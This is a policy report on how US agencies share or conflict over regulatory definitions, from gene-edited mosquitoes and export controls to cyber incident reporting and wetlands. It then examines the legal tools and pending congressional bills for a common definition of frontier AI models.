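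Regulation of Oxitec's genetically engineered mosquitoes moved entirely from FDA to EPA. The British company developed male mosquitoes whose offspring die young, so that releasing enough of them would shrink the local population. FDA initially handled the company's plan for a trial in the Florida Keys, treating the insects' altered DNA as an animal drug. In October 2017, FDA announced that EPA would regulate mosquitoes meant to reduce a mosquito population, as pesticides, while FDA would keep those meant to prevent disease in people or animals. EPA approved a trial of a newer version of Oxitec's mosquito in 2020, and releases in the Keys began the following year.

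The written division by purpose is clear, but the purposes overlap in practice because people mostly want fewer mosquitoes to prevent disease. A company's choice of claim can therefore determine which agency regulates it.

*Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), a report by a National Academies committee, describes limitations, gaps and redundancies that may arise when agencies apply existing statutes to new products. The White House had updated the biotechnology framework that January to clarify the agencies' roles, but the update could not change the statutes.

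In March 2025, President Trump rescinded a 2022 order that had told agencies, among other things, to make biotechnology regulation clearer and more efficient. The following month, FDA approved a pig gene-edited to resist a serious respiratory virus. Nearly forty years after the framework told agencies to seek consistent definitions, FDA regulated the pig under its authority over animal drugs, while a plant with an equally small edit could have avoided premarket approval.

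### One test, applied to two export lists

The United States controls exports of weapons and sensitive goods through two lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers military items, and the Commerce Department's list covers goods with both civilian and military uses, as well as less sensitive military items. Neither list can include every bracket and cable, so both cover parts that are "specially designed" for a listed item.

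Before 2013 the departments used different wording, and Commerce had no general definition of the phrase. An exporter often had to establish what a designer had intended years earlier. Under State's rules, even a bolt could need a license if its maker had designed it for a fighter jet.

On April 16, 2013, the Commerce and State Departments published companion rules that took effect that October. The Commerce Department (2013) adopted a definition that was common to both departments "as much as possible," and the State Department added its version to the arms-export regulations.

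The definition has two steps, which exporters call "catch" and "release." An item is caught if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance described in a control. A part is also caught if it is for use in or with a listed item. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, exporters mainly use the properties test for finished products and materials, and the "for use in or with" test for parts.

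The catch is deliberately broad. A part is then released if it fits any one of several exceptions, including these:

- it is a screw, washer, spring or similar minor part, whatever its shape;
- it has the same function and performance as a part already used in a less controlled product that has entered production, and the same or equivalent form and fit;
- its developers knew that it would go into both controlled and less controlled products;
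- its developers made it for general use, with no particular product in mind.

Developers need records from the time of development to rely on the last two exceptions, so intent still matters. But an exporter can often avoid the question of intent by showing that the same part is already in an ordinary product.

State and Commerce both use the phrase "specially designed," but only one department's list ends up covering a part because exporters check the lists in a set order. An exporter starts with State's list. If that list does not name the part and the part does not meet State's "specially designed" test, the exporter checks Commerce's military entries and then the rest of Commerce's list.

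Suppose a company makes a metal bracket that isn't named on either list. The table shows how the bracket's classification depends on which aircraft use it, and includes a screw for comparison. All the aircraft are in production, and no earlier government ruling applies.

| Part | State's test | Commerce's military test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket made only for the F-35 | Caught | Not reached | State license |
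| Bracket made only for the F-16 | Not caught, because State's entry for parts does not include the F-16 | Caught | Commerce's military controls |
| Same bracket in the F-35 and in an unarmed military trainer on Commerce's list | Released, because the trainer is not on State's list | Caught, because the trainer is on Commerce's list for military reasons | Commerce's military controls |
| Same bracket in the F-35 and in a civilian airliner | Released | Released | Commerce's civilian controls |
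| Screw made only for the F-35 | Released | Released | Commerce's civilian controls |

The third row shows why the departments could share a definition without using identical wording. Each department exempts a part that also fits a less controlled product, but they use different lists to decide what counts as less controlled. If Commerce had copied State's exception exactly, neither department's military controls would have covered the bracket in the trainer.

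An exporter unsure which department controls a part can ask State for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination. State consults Commerce and the Defense Department, then decides which list applies. The swap regulators also have a procedure for classifying products, but neither can decide for both.

Exporters found the new test difficult at first. In Export Compliance Manager, lawyers at Steptoe recall "a great deal of frustration and confusion" and offer advice drawn from nearly a decade of experience. Their account is a practitioners' impression and does not show how often companies classify parts correctly. Still, the definition has lasted thirteen years, under four presidencies.

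### A model definition for cyber incidents

A company that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it to several agencies. In 2022 Congress created a council of federal officials to study the problem, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published the council's findings in September 2023. *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023) counts 45 reporting requirements in force at 22 agencies, plus seven proposed requirements. Eight agencies had requirements in the financial sector alone.

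The agencies disagreed about which cyber incidents companies had to report. Some required a report after a "substantial loss," and others after a "disruption" or a "serious impact." They also disagreed about whether a company had to report an incident it was still investigating. Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, according to Wiley Rein's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023).

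DHS proposed a model definition for agencies to adopt wherever possible. A company would report an incident that led to any of the following, or that could reasonably do so while the company was still investigating:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a network or system;
- a disruption or significant harm to the company's operations;
- the exposure of non-public personal information about a significant number of people;
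- a potential disruption to other critical infrastructure.

The usual deadline would be 72 hours after the company reasonably believed that a reportable incident had occurred. DHS also suggested that agencies consider excluding breaches in which encryption had made the stolen data useless.

Agencies did not have to adopt the council's recommendations, and Simon and colleagues explain that some could not, because certain statutes set their own definitions or deadlines. The council therefore asked Congress to let agencies follow the recommendations despite those statutes. No such bill was pending when Simon and colleagues wrote.

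The clearest adoption of the model definition came from within DHS. The Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) uses nearly the same four conditions for ships, ports and offshore facilities. It adds a fifth for incidents that may otherwise lead to a "transportation security incident," an existing term in maritime law. The fifth condition covers the risk that most concerns the Coast Guard, while a company that already understood the model definition would have little new to learn.

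CISA, another part of DHS, did not adopt the model as written. Its *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a proposed rule for many industries, followed the agency's own statute more closely. An incident would count only once it had actually caused one of the stated harms. The definition had a separate condition for break-ins through a supplier or cloud provider.

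Suppose somebody uses a stolen password to enter the cargo-scheduling system of a publicly traded port company. The port is working normally, but the company is still investigating and thinks the intruder could shut the system down.

| Source | Must the company report yet? | Deadline once it must |
|---|---|---|
| DHS model | Yes, because a disruption could reasonably follow | Usually 72 hours |
| Coast Guard rule | Yes, for the same reason | Without delay |
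| CISA proposal | No, unless the break-in has already caused a listed harm | 72 hours |
| SEC rule | Only if the company decides that the incident is material to investors | Four business days after that decision |

The SEC has good reason to use a different test, because it requires public disclosure for investors, not an early warning to officials. CISA's test differs from the Coast Guard's partly because of CISA's statute. Congress gave CISA another way to reduce duplication. A company can skip the report to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another agency within a similar timeframe and the two agencies have agreed to share reports. The agencies need compatible reports for this, but not identical definitions.

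CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing its rule and then a target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It also missed its next target of September, but sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. The review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA acknowledged that many commenters wanted clearer definitions and a closer match with other federal requirements, so the final text could move closer to the model.

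Three years after the report, the model definition has clearly influenced one important rule. That is better than nothing for a nonbinding text that took agencies little effort to produce, but companies still have to compare several definitions during a cyberattack. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defense contractors and public companies will still have separate duties after CISA's rule takes effect.

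### A shared definition that keeps changing

Agencies can agree on a definition and still leave people unsure what it covers. EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers both enforce the Clean Water Act, which applies to "waters of the United States." The Corps issues permits for filling in wetlands and streams, and EPA is responsible for most other programs under the act. The two agencies define the phrase together so that landowners don't face a different boundary from each one.

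But Congress never specified which wetlands and streams count. National Law Review's *New WOTUS Rule* (2026) describes how coverage has changed. The first Trump administration's narrower 2020 rule lasted until 2021. The Biden administration adopted a broader rule in January 2023. Four months later, the Supreme Court narrowed the act's reach in *Sackett v. EPA*, and the agencies had to amend their rule. Because of separate lawsuits, they applied the amended rule in only about half the states and used older regulations in the rest.

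In March 2025 the agencies issued joint guidance on the ruling. Mondaq's *WOTUS Snapshots* (2026) explains that a wetland had to directly abut a covered body of water, so that it was difficult to tell where the water ended and the wetland began. That November the agencies proposed a new definition that would cover a stream if it flowed all year or at least during the wet season. EPA (2026) announced another proposal on September 4, 2026, with a stricter alternative.

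National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Propose Additional Revisions* (2026) describes the alternative, which would require water every day of the year, with some exceptions. It would allow predictable dry spells of up to 30 consecutive days. It would set no such limit on extreme droughts, but after five continuous years the agencies would treat the dry conditions as normal.

Suppose a stream flows throughout the wet season and dries up for 40 days every summer. It would meet the flow requirement in the November 2025 proposal but not the one in the September 2026 alternative. A builder who wanted to fill in part of the stream might need a federal permit under the proposal but not under the alternative, although the same two agencies wrote both.

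The comment period on the alternative closed on October 9. The agencies do not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. National Law Review expected one in late 2026 or early 2027, possibly followed by more litigation.

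## What legal authority do agencies need to adopt a common definition?

EPA and the Army Corps can revise their definition of protected waters together because both enforce the Clean Water Act. The agencies that deal with frontier models share no such statute. BIS works under export-control law, Treasury under the laws that authorize its investment program, and the FTC under consumer-protection law, while the NSA got its role in designating models from an executive order. These agencies could agree on a definition, but whether anyone had to follow it would depend on the legal tool they used.

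The law review article *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) surveys how agencies coordinate when their powers overlap. The table lists six tools, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Time it takes | Can a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The agency that has to consult | Weeks or months | Usually only the duty to consult, if a statute imposes one |
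| Memorandum of understanding | The agencies that sign, in principle | Often months | Generally no |
| Cross-reference to another agency's definition | Companies under the adopting agency's rule | One rulemaking | Yes |
| Joint rule | Companies under each agency's rule | About a year for car standards, 27 months for swaps | Yes |
| White House direction | Officials in the executive branch | Days for an order, longer for rules that carry it out | Companies generally cannot sue to enforce it |
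| Statute naming one agency to define the term | Everyone the statute covers, including other agencies if it says so | As long as Congress takes, plus a rulemaking | Yes |

### Consultation

Laws that require one agency to consult another differ in how much power they give the second agency. Under the federal pesticide law, EPA must ask the Departments of Agriculture and Health and Human Services for their opinions before it issues regulations. If they answer in writing within 30 days, EPA must publish their comments and its response. When federal energy regulators license hydropower dams, they must adopt other agencies' recommendations unless they find a conflict with the law, in which case they must publish their reasons. The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste without EPA's agreement.

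The duties to consult about frontier models are at the weak end of this range. Treasury must consult Commerce when it reviews its compute thresholds, and the NSA director must consult several officials about the threshold for covered frontier models, but neither has to follow the advice. Congress could require Treasury to get Commerce's agreement before changing a threshold, which would keep the two agencies' definitions closer together. But this would also let Commerce block an update, so an outdated threshold might stay in place if the agencies could not agree on a replacement.

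### Memoranda of understanding

Freeman and Rossi explain that courts generally cannot enforce or review a memorandum of understanding between agencies, even though it looks like a contract. Most of these memoranda are under ten pages. When Freeman and Rossi wrote, there was no central database of them and no general policy on what they had to contain.

Agencies can also sign a memorandum and then ignore it. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate federal permits for power lines on federal land, because companies were waiting years for them. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but it had little effect, and companies still had to apply to one agency after another. In 2009, with White House involvement, the agencies negotiated a second agreement that set timelines and provided for a single review.

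BIS and Treasury could use a memorandum to agree on how to count training compute, including whether synthetic data counts, and to share their calculations for particular models. But the memorandum could not change the thresholds in Treasury's published rule. If an agreement set policy that companies had to follow, the agencies might have to put it through the normal rulemaking process.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal agency that advises others on procedure. Its Recommendation 2012-5, which draws on research by Freeman and Rossi, suggests that agencies publish memoranda that affect the public, and that they include measures of progress in their memoranda and set expiry dates that force a review. It also urges agencies to consult each other before their initial positions become fixed. These precautions are sensible, but they are only advice. The recommendation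 cites a government audit in which seven of nine financial regulators had no written policies for coordinating their rules under Dodd-Frank, although Congress had just ordered them to write many rules together.

### Cross-references

An agency can borrow another agency's definition in its own rule. Within the Transportation Department, for instance, one office writes the rules on hazardous materials, and the aviation and trucking agencies enforce them. An agency can also publish a model rule for others to copy with small changes, as the Justice Department did for civil rights.

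The borrowing agency still has to complete its own rulemaking, which can take years. It can skip the public comment period for "good cause," when the usual steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." Van Arsdale and Frazier describe a 1992 case in which a court accepted this reason for weekly limits on farm product sales. Officials had relied on the exception for decades because they could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. An agency could make a similar argument about AI, but a definition may stay in force for years, much longer than a weekly limit. A legal deadline is not good cause by itself, although one too short to allow for comments might be.

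BIS can change its definitions more freely than most agencies. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted export-control functions from the usual rulemaking steps and from ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. If another agency had borrowed a BIS definition, BIS could therefore change it long before that agency finished taking comments on the same change.

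A regulation can adopt only a fixed version of an outside standard, so it can end up covering too much as models improve. Suppose a rule covers any model that scores above 60 percent on version 2 of a public hacking test. If ordinary models score 80 percent two years later, the rule would cover almost every model until the agency amended it, even if the test's makers had published a harder version 3. Congress avoided this problem for toys by telling the Consumer Product Safety Commission to bring future revisions of a private safety standard into its rules.

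The Office of the Federal Register normally requires an agency to print its rules in full rather than refer to another agency's regulation, with exceptions such as a cross-reference that a statute or executive order requires. An agency that uses a cross-reference must also specify whether it is adopting later amendments. If the FTC adopted a BIS threshold without specifying this, companies would not know whether a change by BIS had also changed the FTC's rule.

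### Joint rules

In a joint rule, agencies agree on a single text and explanation, which they may print once or repeat in each agency's regulations. Joint rules are uncommon. Freeman and Rossi report 139 in 2010, or 3.9 percent of all federal rules that year, up from 98 in 2008.

The main example is a joint rule on cars. EPA had authority over greenhouse gases, which it measured in grams per mile, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel-economy standards in miles per gallon. The two agencies were also preparing to use different models of how quickly and cheaply car technology would improve, so they could have reached different standards from the same facts. President Obama announced in May 2009 that they would write the standards together, and they published the final rule a year later. It set an average for 2016 of 35.5 miles per gallon, or 250 grams of carbon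 dioxide per mile.

The agencies' powers remained separate under the rule. EPA could give manufacturers credit for better air conditioners much more freely than NHTSA could. NHTSA could let a manufacturer pay a fine instead of meeting the standard, an option the Clean Air Act did not give EPA.

BIS and Treasury could similarly adopt one method of counting training compute and keep their own exemptions. They would probably need more than a year, though. The car companies had signed letters promising not to challenge the standards in court, and the President had made the rule a priority. The SEC and CFTC took more than twice as long on swaps rules, even though Congress had directly ordered them to act.

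Each agency issuing a joint rule also needs its own legal authority to do so. If a court found that one agency had exceeded its authority, it could strike down that agency's part of the rule and leave the rest in force. The common definition would then apply to only some of the companies it was written for.

### Direction from the White House

The President can tell agencies in the executive branch to use a common definition, as President Biden did in Executive Order 14110. He can also use the review of new rules to find conflicting definitions. Since 1993, agencies have had to send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, for review. A rule can count as significant if it creates a serious inconsistency with another agency's work, so OIRA is well placed to notice two incompatible definitions. Its review typically adds several months, according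 to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, though OIRA or Congress can waive it.

Independent agencies such as the FTC and FCC used to be exempt from submitting their rules for this review. President Trump ended that exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). The order also requires the chairmen of independent agencies to consult the White House about their policies, and lets OMB adjust how the agencies spend their money. It gives the President and the attorney general final authority over legal questions for everyone in the executive branch. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

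The order had a weakness, because a law protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. President Trump fired two of them anyway in March 2025, and one, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the protection. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power by writing binding rules and enforcing the law, so the President must be able to remove its commissioners at will.

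The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar removal protections at dozens of other agencies now appear legally vulnerable. In a separate case decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors. Congress can still make independent agencies harder to direct, for instance by requiring a supermajority of commissioners to approve a rule.

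After *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss an FTC commissioner who refuses to adopt the same definition of frontier models as Commerce, but he cannot give the FTC a power that Congress never granted. Government employees must follow his legal opinions, though judges can disagree with those opinions. Executive Order 14215 creates no rights that a company can enforce, so a developer facing two definitions could not sue under it to make the agencies choose one.

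OIRA's review also misses decisions that agencies make without issuing a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that Commerce's June 2026 letter restricting two Anthropic models had no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). A common definition would achieve little if agencies could bypass it by letter.

### A statute that names one agency

Congress could direct one agency to define "frontier model" and require the others to use its definition. It has done something similar with nuclear waste. EPA sets environmental standards for radioactive releases from waste repositories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to grant each license, but its decisions must be consistent with those standards.

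To create a common definition, a law that lets one agency define frontier models must also direct other agencies to use that definition. If the law let Commerce define the term only for a new reporting program, Treasury could keep its own thresholds for investments. Congress can also order agencies to write the definition together, as it did with swaps in section 712 of Dodd-Frank, or require the lead agency to get another agency's agreement.

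If a statute requires agencies to adopt a common definition, companies and others with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce it. They can ask a court to set aside a definition that goes beyond the statute, or to order an agency to act after it misses a deadline. The court could not write the definition itself, so a lawsuit over a missed deadline might produce little more than a new deadline.

Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can blur who is accountable to whom and give ordinary executive agencies some of the independence of a commission. She prefers to fix this by involving the President before the agencies coordinate. Congress could do that here by having OMB settle disputes over the definition, much as the Financial Stability Oversight Council can settle disputes over the joint swap rules.

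### Staying within the statute

An agency that adopts a common definition can apply it only within its own powers. The FTC could use the definition in a rule against deceptive claims about advanced models, but adopting it would not let the FTC license the release of those models.

The letter to Anthropic tested this limit. Its license requirement covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export rules cover the "release" of "technology" to a foreign person, but somebody who types questions into a chatbot doesn't receive the model. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that individual answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects to this theory because the letter named the models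 themselves and identified no controlled items or answers. The essay adds that Commerce may have been restricting potential access, which BIS had previously said is not a release.

Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). However, access to Mythos 5 stayed limited into July. No court appears to have ruled on whether the original letter was lawful.

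### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

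*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses a dispute over motors to show the difference. Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors," a term it had defined too loosely to settle every case. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won under *Chevron*.

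Today the judge would compare the two readings and choose the better one. The department could still argue that the power to set standards implies a power to define the motors, but it would be less likely to win. An agency would have the same difficulty if Congress told it to regulate "frontier models" without saying who decides which models those are.

*Loper Bright* lets agencies define terms when Congress clearly asks them to. The majority acknowledged that some statutes "expressly delegate" the power to give a term its meaning (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era*, 2024). In such cases, "courts must respect the delegation" (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024), while checking that the agency stays within it. The judge still interprets the statute, but the best interpretation is that Congress gave the choice to the agency.

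The wording of that grant would determine how far an agency could update a definition of frontier models. Congress might write any of these three versions:

- The law regulates "frontier models" and says nothing about who defines them. Commerce could publish a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a judge could decide that the term means something else.
- The law covers models above a compute threshold that Commerce sets and updates. Commerce could safely change the number, but probably could not replace it with a test of hacking ability.
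- The law tells Commerce to define frontier models by rule, considering their training compute, capabilities and risks. Commerce could change both the number and the kind of test.

The third version suits a fast-changing technology best and would also be the easiest for several agencies to share. Agencies cannot make up for a missing grant of authority by agreeing with each other. In 2012, while *Chevron* was still law, Freeman and Rossi expected that courts would be unlikely to defer to agencies merely because several of them agreed. They thought a decision would do better in court if coordination had improved the analysis behind it. That still holds after *Loper Bright*, because a well-reasoned joint explanation is more likely to persuade a judge.

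### Major questions and nondelegation

The major questions doctrine also limits an agency's power to define terms, because the agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think defining frontier AI could count as such a power in some contexts. The duties attached to the definition would probably matter more than the definition itself. A quarterly report is a minor burden, but requiring a license to release any advanced model could affect a large part of the economy.

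In February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected a similarly broad claim of authority in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, holding that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not authorize the President to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Treasury's investment rule originally rested on the same law. But restricting foreign transactions is much closer to what that law describes than collecting tariffs is, and the fiscal 2026 defense act has since given the program its own legal basis. A broad licensing system for American AI models would have neither advantage.

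Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give its lawmaking power to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. This test is lenient, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. Some lawyers expected the Court to tighten the test, but it declined in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, when it upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A law that told the Commerce Department to identify models that seriously threaten national security, and listed factors to consider, would very likely satisfy the test.

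### Could a secret threshold bind anyone?

Due process requires the government to give people fair notice of what the law demands before punishing them. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against two television networks because the FCC had tightened its policy only after the programs aired. A federal statute also bars an agency from using a rule against someone who had no actual notice of it if the agency should have published the rule but did not.

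The classified threshold for covered frontier models does not raise this problem now, because developers take part voluntarily. But Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. For example, Congress could require developers to give the government 30 days of access to any model above the NSA's threshold before releasing it, and fine those that did not.

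The best argument for allowing this is that the government can notify each developer privately. Under the White House order, developers can already ask whether a model is covered. A company that receives a written answer knows its duties, even if it never learns how the NSA reached its decision. Export officials have long worked this way. Just Security explains that Commerce regularly sends chip companies unpublished "is-informed" letters that impose license requirements for particular customers.

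Courts have allowed some secrecy in other fields. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), a federal appeals court rejected a passenger's challenge to an airport identification policy whose text was secret. Airline staff had told him what the policy required, and the only consequence of refusing was that he could not board. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), another appeals court considered an order forcing a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. It held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence.

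Private notice works less well for AI developers than for airline passengers or chip exporters. A passenger can show identification in a few seconds, and an exporter can hold a shipment. An AI developer may spend months and hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before the NSA can test it, and cannot design the model to stay below a threshold it has never seen. If the developer went to court, a judge could read the classified tests in private, but the company's lawyers might be unable to point out errors. They would also struggle to show that the NSA had treated a competitor's similar model more leniently.

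Chip letters are also a narrow precedent. They usually name a customer or product, so the recipient knows what to stop doing. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, since it cut off almost all foreign access to models that had faced no export controls.

Most cases would probably depend on when the duty began. If a developer released a model on March 1 and the NSA designated it on March 15, a fine for the release would be hard to defend, because the developer could not have known the rule applied. A duty to restrict access from March 15 onward would be much easier to defend, provided that a statute authorized it and the developer could respond to an unclassified summary of the reasons. Congress could reduce the remaining uncertainty by requiring every developer above a published compute threshold to submit its model for testing. The developer would then know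 from the start that it had to wait for an answer, and only the test itself would be secret.

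## How would bills in Congress define frontier models?

Agencies cannot impose a common definition on one another, but Congress could set one by statute. Since June 2026, members of Congress have proposed several laws on frontier models, and the AI company Anthropic has circulated its own draft. All of the main proposals rely on the Commerce Department. But a new law could also add another definition. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would create a new regulator with its own definition and leave every existing definition in place.

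### The proposals

The Great American AI Act came first, as a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft's main duties would fall on companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. The draft would also give CAISI a basis in statute and authorize $100 million a year for it through fiscal 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

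On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they had developed as part of the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan issued a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal support.

Two stricter proposals followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, the licensing bill. Anthropic's draft became public in October, when CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described it, citing a Politico report.

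The table compares their tests. "Not reported" marks a point that the published accounts named in this section do not describe.

| Proposal | Model test | Company test | Who may change the numbers | Must other agencies use the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Frontier model, in terms that appear to follow state laws | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Not reported | Not reported |
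| FRONTIER Act (July) | General-purpose model above 10^26 operations, counting later training | Two higher tiers, each requiring both revenue and AI spending over 36 months | A new Commerce under secretary, upward only | No |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision (November) | No change reported | No change reported | No change reported | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models; figure not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
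| MONITOR Act | Advanced models; figure not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models; figure not reported | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Not reported | Not reported; only Commerce could seek to suspend a model |

The figures for Anthropic come from its June policy framework, on which it based the draft (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)).

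### Counting compute under the July FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "foundation model" would count as a frontier model once its training passed 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or fractions. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and made adaptable to many different tasks.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification." This settles a question that BIS left open in 2024, when it proposed to cover any single "training run" above the threshold. Suppose a developer uses these amounts:

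- 7 × 10^25 operations for initial training in January;
- 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning in May, for a total of 9 × 10^25;
- 1.5 × 10^25 for more reinforcement learning in September, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26.

The model becomes a frontier model in September, even though no single stage comes close to the threshold. The developer must then publish a report on the new version before or when releasing it.

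The bill does not mention computing used to generate synthetic training data. When a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, the bill also has no rule for adding the operations used to train the larger model to the smaller model's total. New York's legislature covered such distilled models in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

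Fine-tuning someone else's model is harder to classify. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 to do so, the total is 2.01 × 10^26, and the result looks like a frontier model. But the bill's duties fall on an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of," such a model, and a company responsible for half a percent of the computing could argue that it did neither.

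Another problem is that the bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Releasing the weights takes no training compute, so the term makes little sense in a count of operations. Congress could easily fix this in committee.

The July text would also leave open the clearest gap in the current federal definitions, which is their coverage of American biology models. It has no lower threshold for these models, and a model built only to work with DNA or protein sequences may not count as a foundation model.

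### Revenue and spending tiers

Under the July bill, every developer of a frontier model has some duties, and developers in two higher tiers have more. A company reaches a higher tier only if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test, which cover the previous 36 months and include its affiliates' figures. The company has to check whether it passes them on the first day of every month.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
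|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; register with Commerce; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

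AI spending includes development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. The bill counts these costs when a company pays or incurs them, so the company cannot stay out of a tier by spreading them over several years in its accounts.

Whether a bill joins its tests with "and" or "or" matters as much here as it did in California's vetoed SB 1047. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized an exemption for big developers with no revenue, citing Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as an example. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors kept a revenue minimum but set it much lower than in the June draft. Anthropic's framework would cover a company that met either test.

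The next table applies the three company tests to four hypothetical developers. Each has trained a model that meets the model test in all three proposals.

| Invented developer | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue; $1.5 billion of AI research spending in each of the past two years | Not large | Frontier developer only | Covered |
| Start-up with $60 million in AI revenue last year and $100 million over 36 months; $500 million of AI spending last year and $1.2 billion over 36 months | Not large | Large | Not covered |
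| Retailer with $40 billion in yearly sales, none from AI; $300 million of AI spending over 36 months | Large | Frontier developer only | Not covered |
| AI company with $4 billion in revenue last year and $7 billion over 36 months; $6 billion of AI spending last year and $12 billion over 36 months | Large | Very large | Covered |

All three tests cover the established AI company, as most drafters would want. The no-revenue start-up is a bigger problem for the FRONTIER Act than the retailer, because the start-up spends ten times as much on AI as the retailer does and would still have to file only the basic reports.

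### Thresholds that can only rise

The July bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending figures but not lower them.

The instructions for using this power could support either raising or lowering the thresholds. The Under Secretary must choose the levels that best cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency." Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If such a model fell below the threshold, the Under Secretary could study it and publish a finding that it was dangerous, but only Congress could extend coverage to it.

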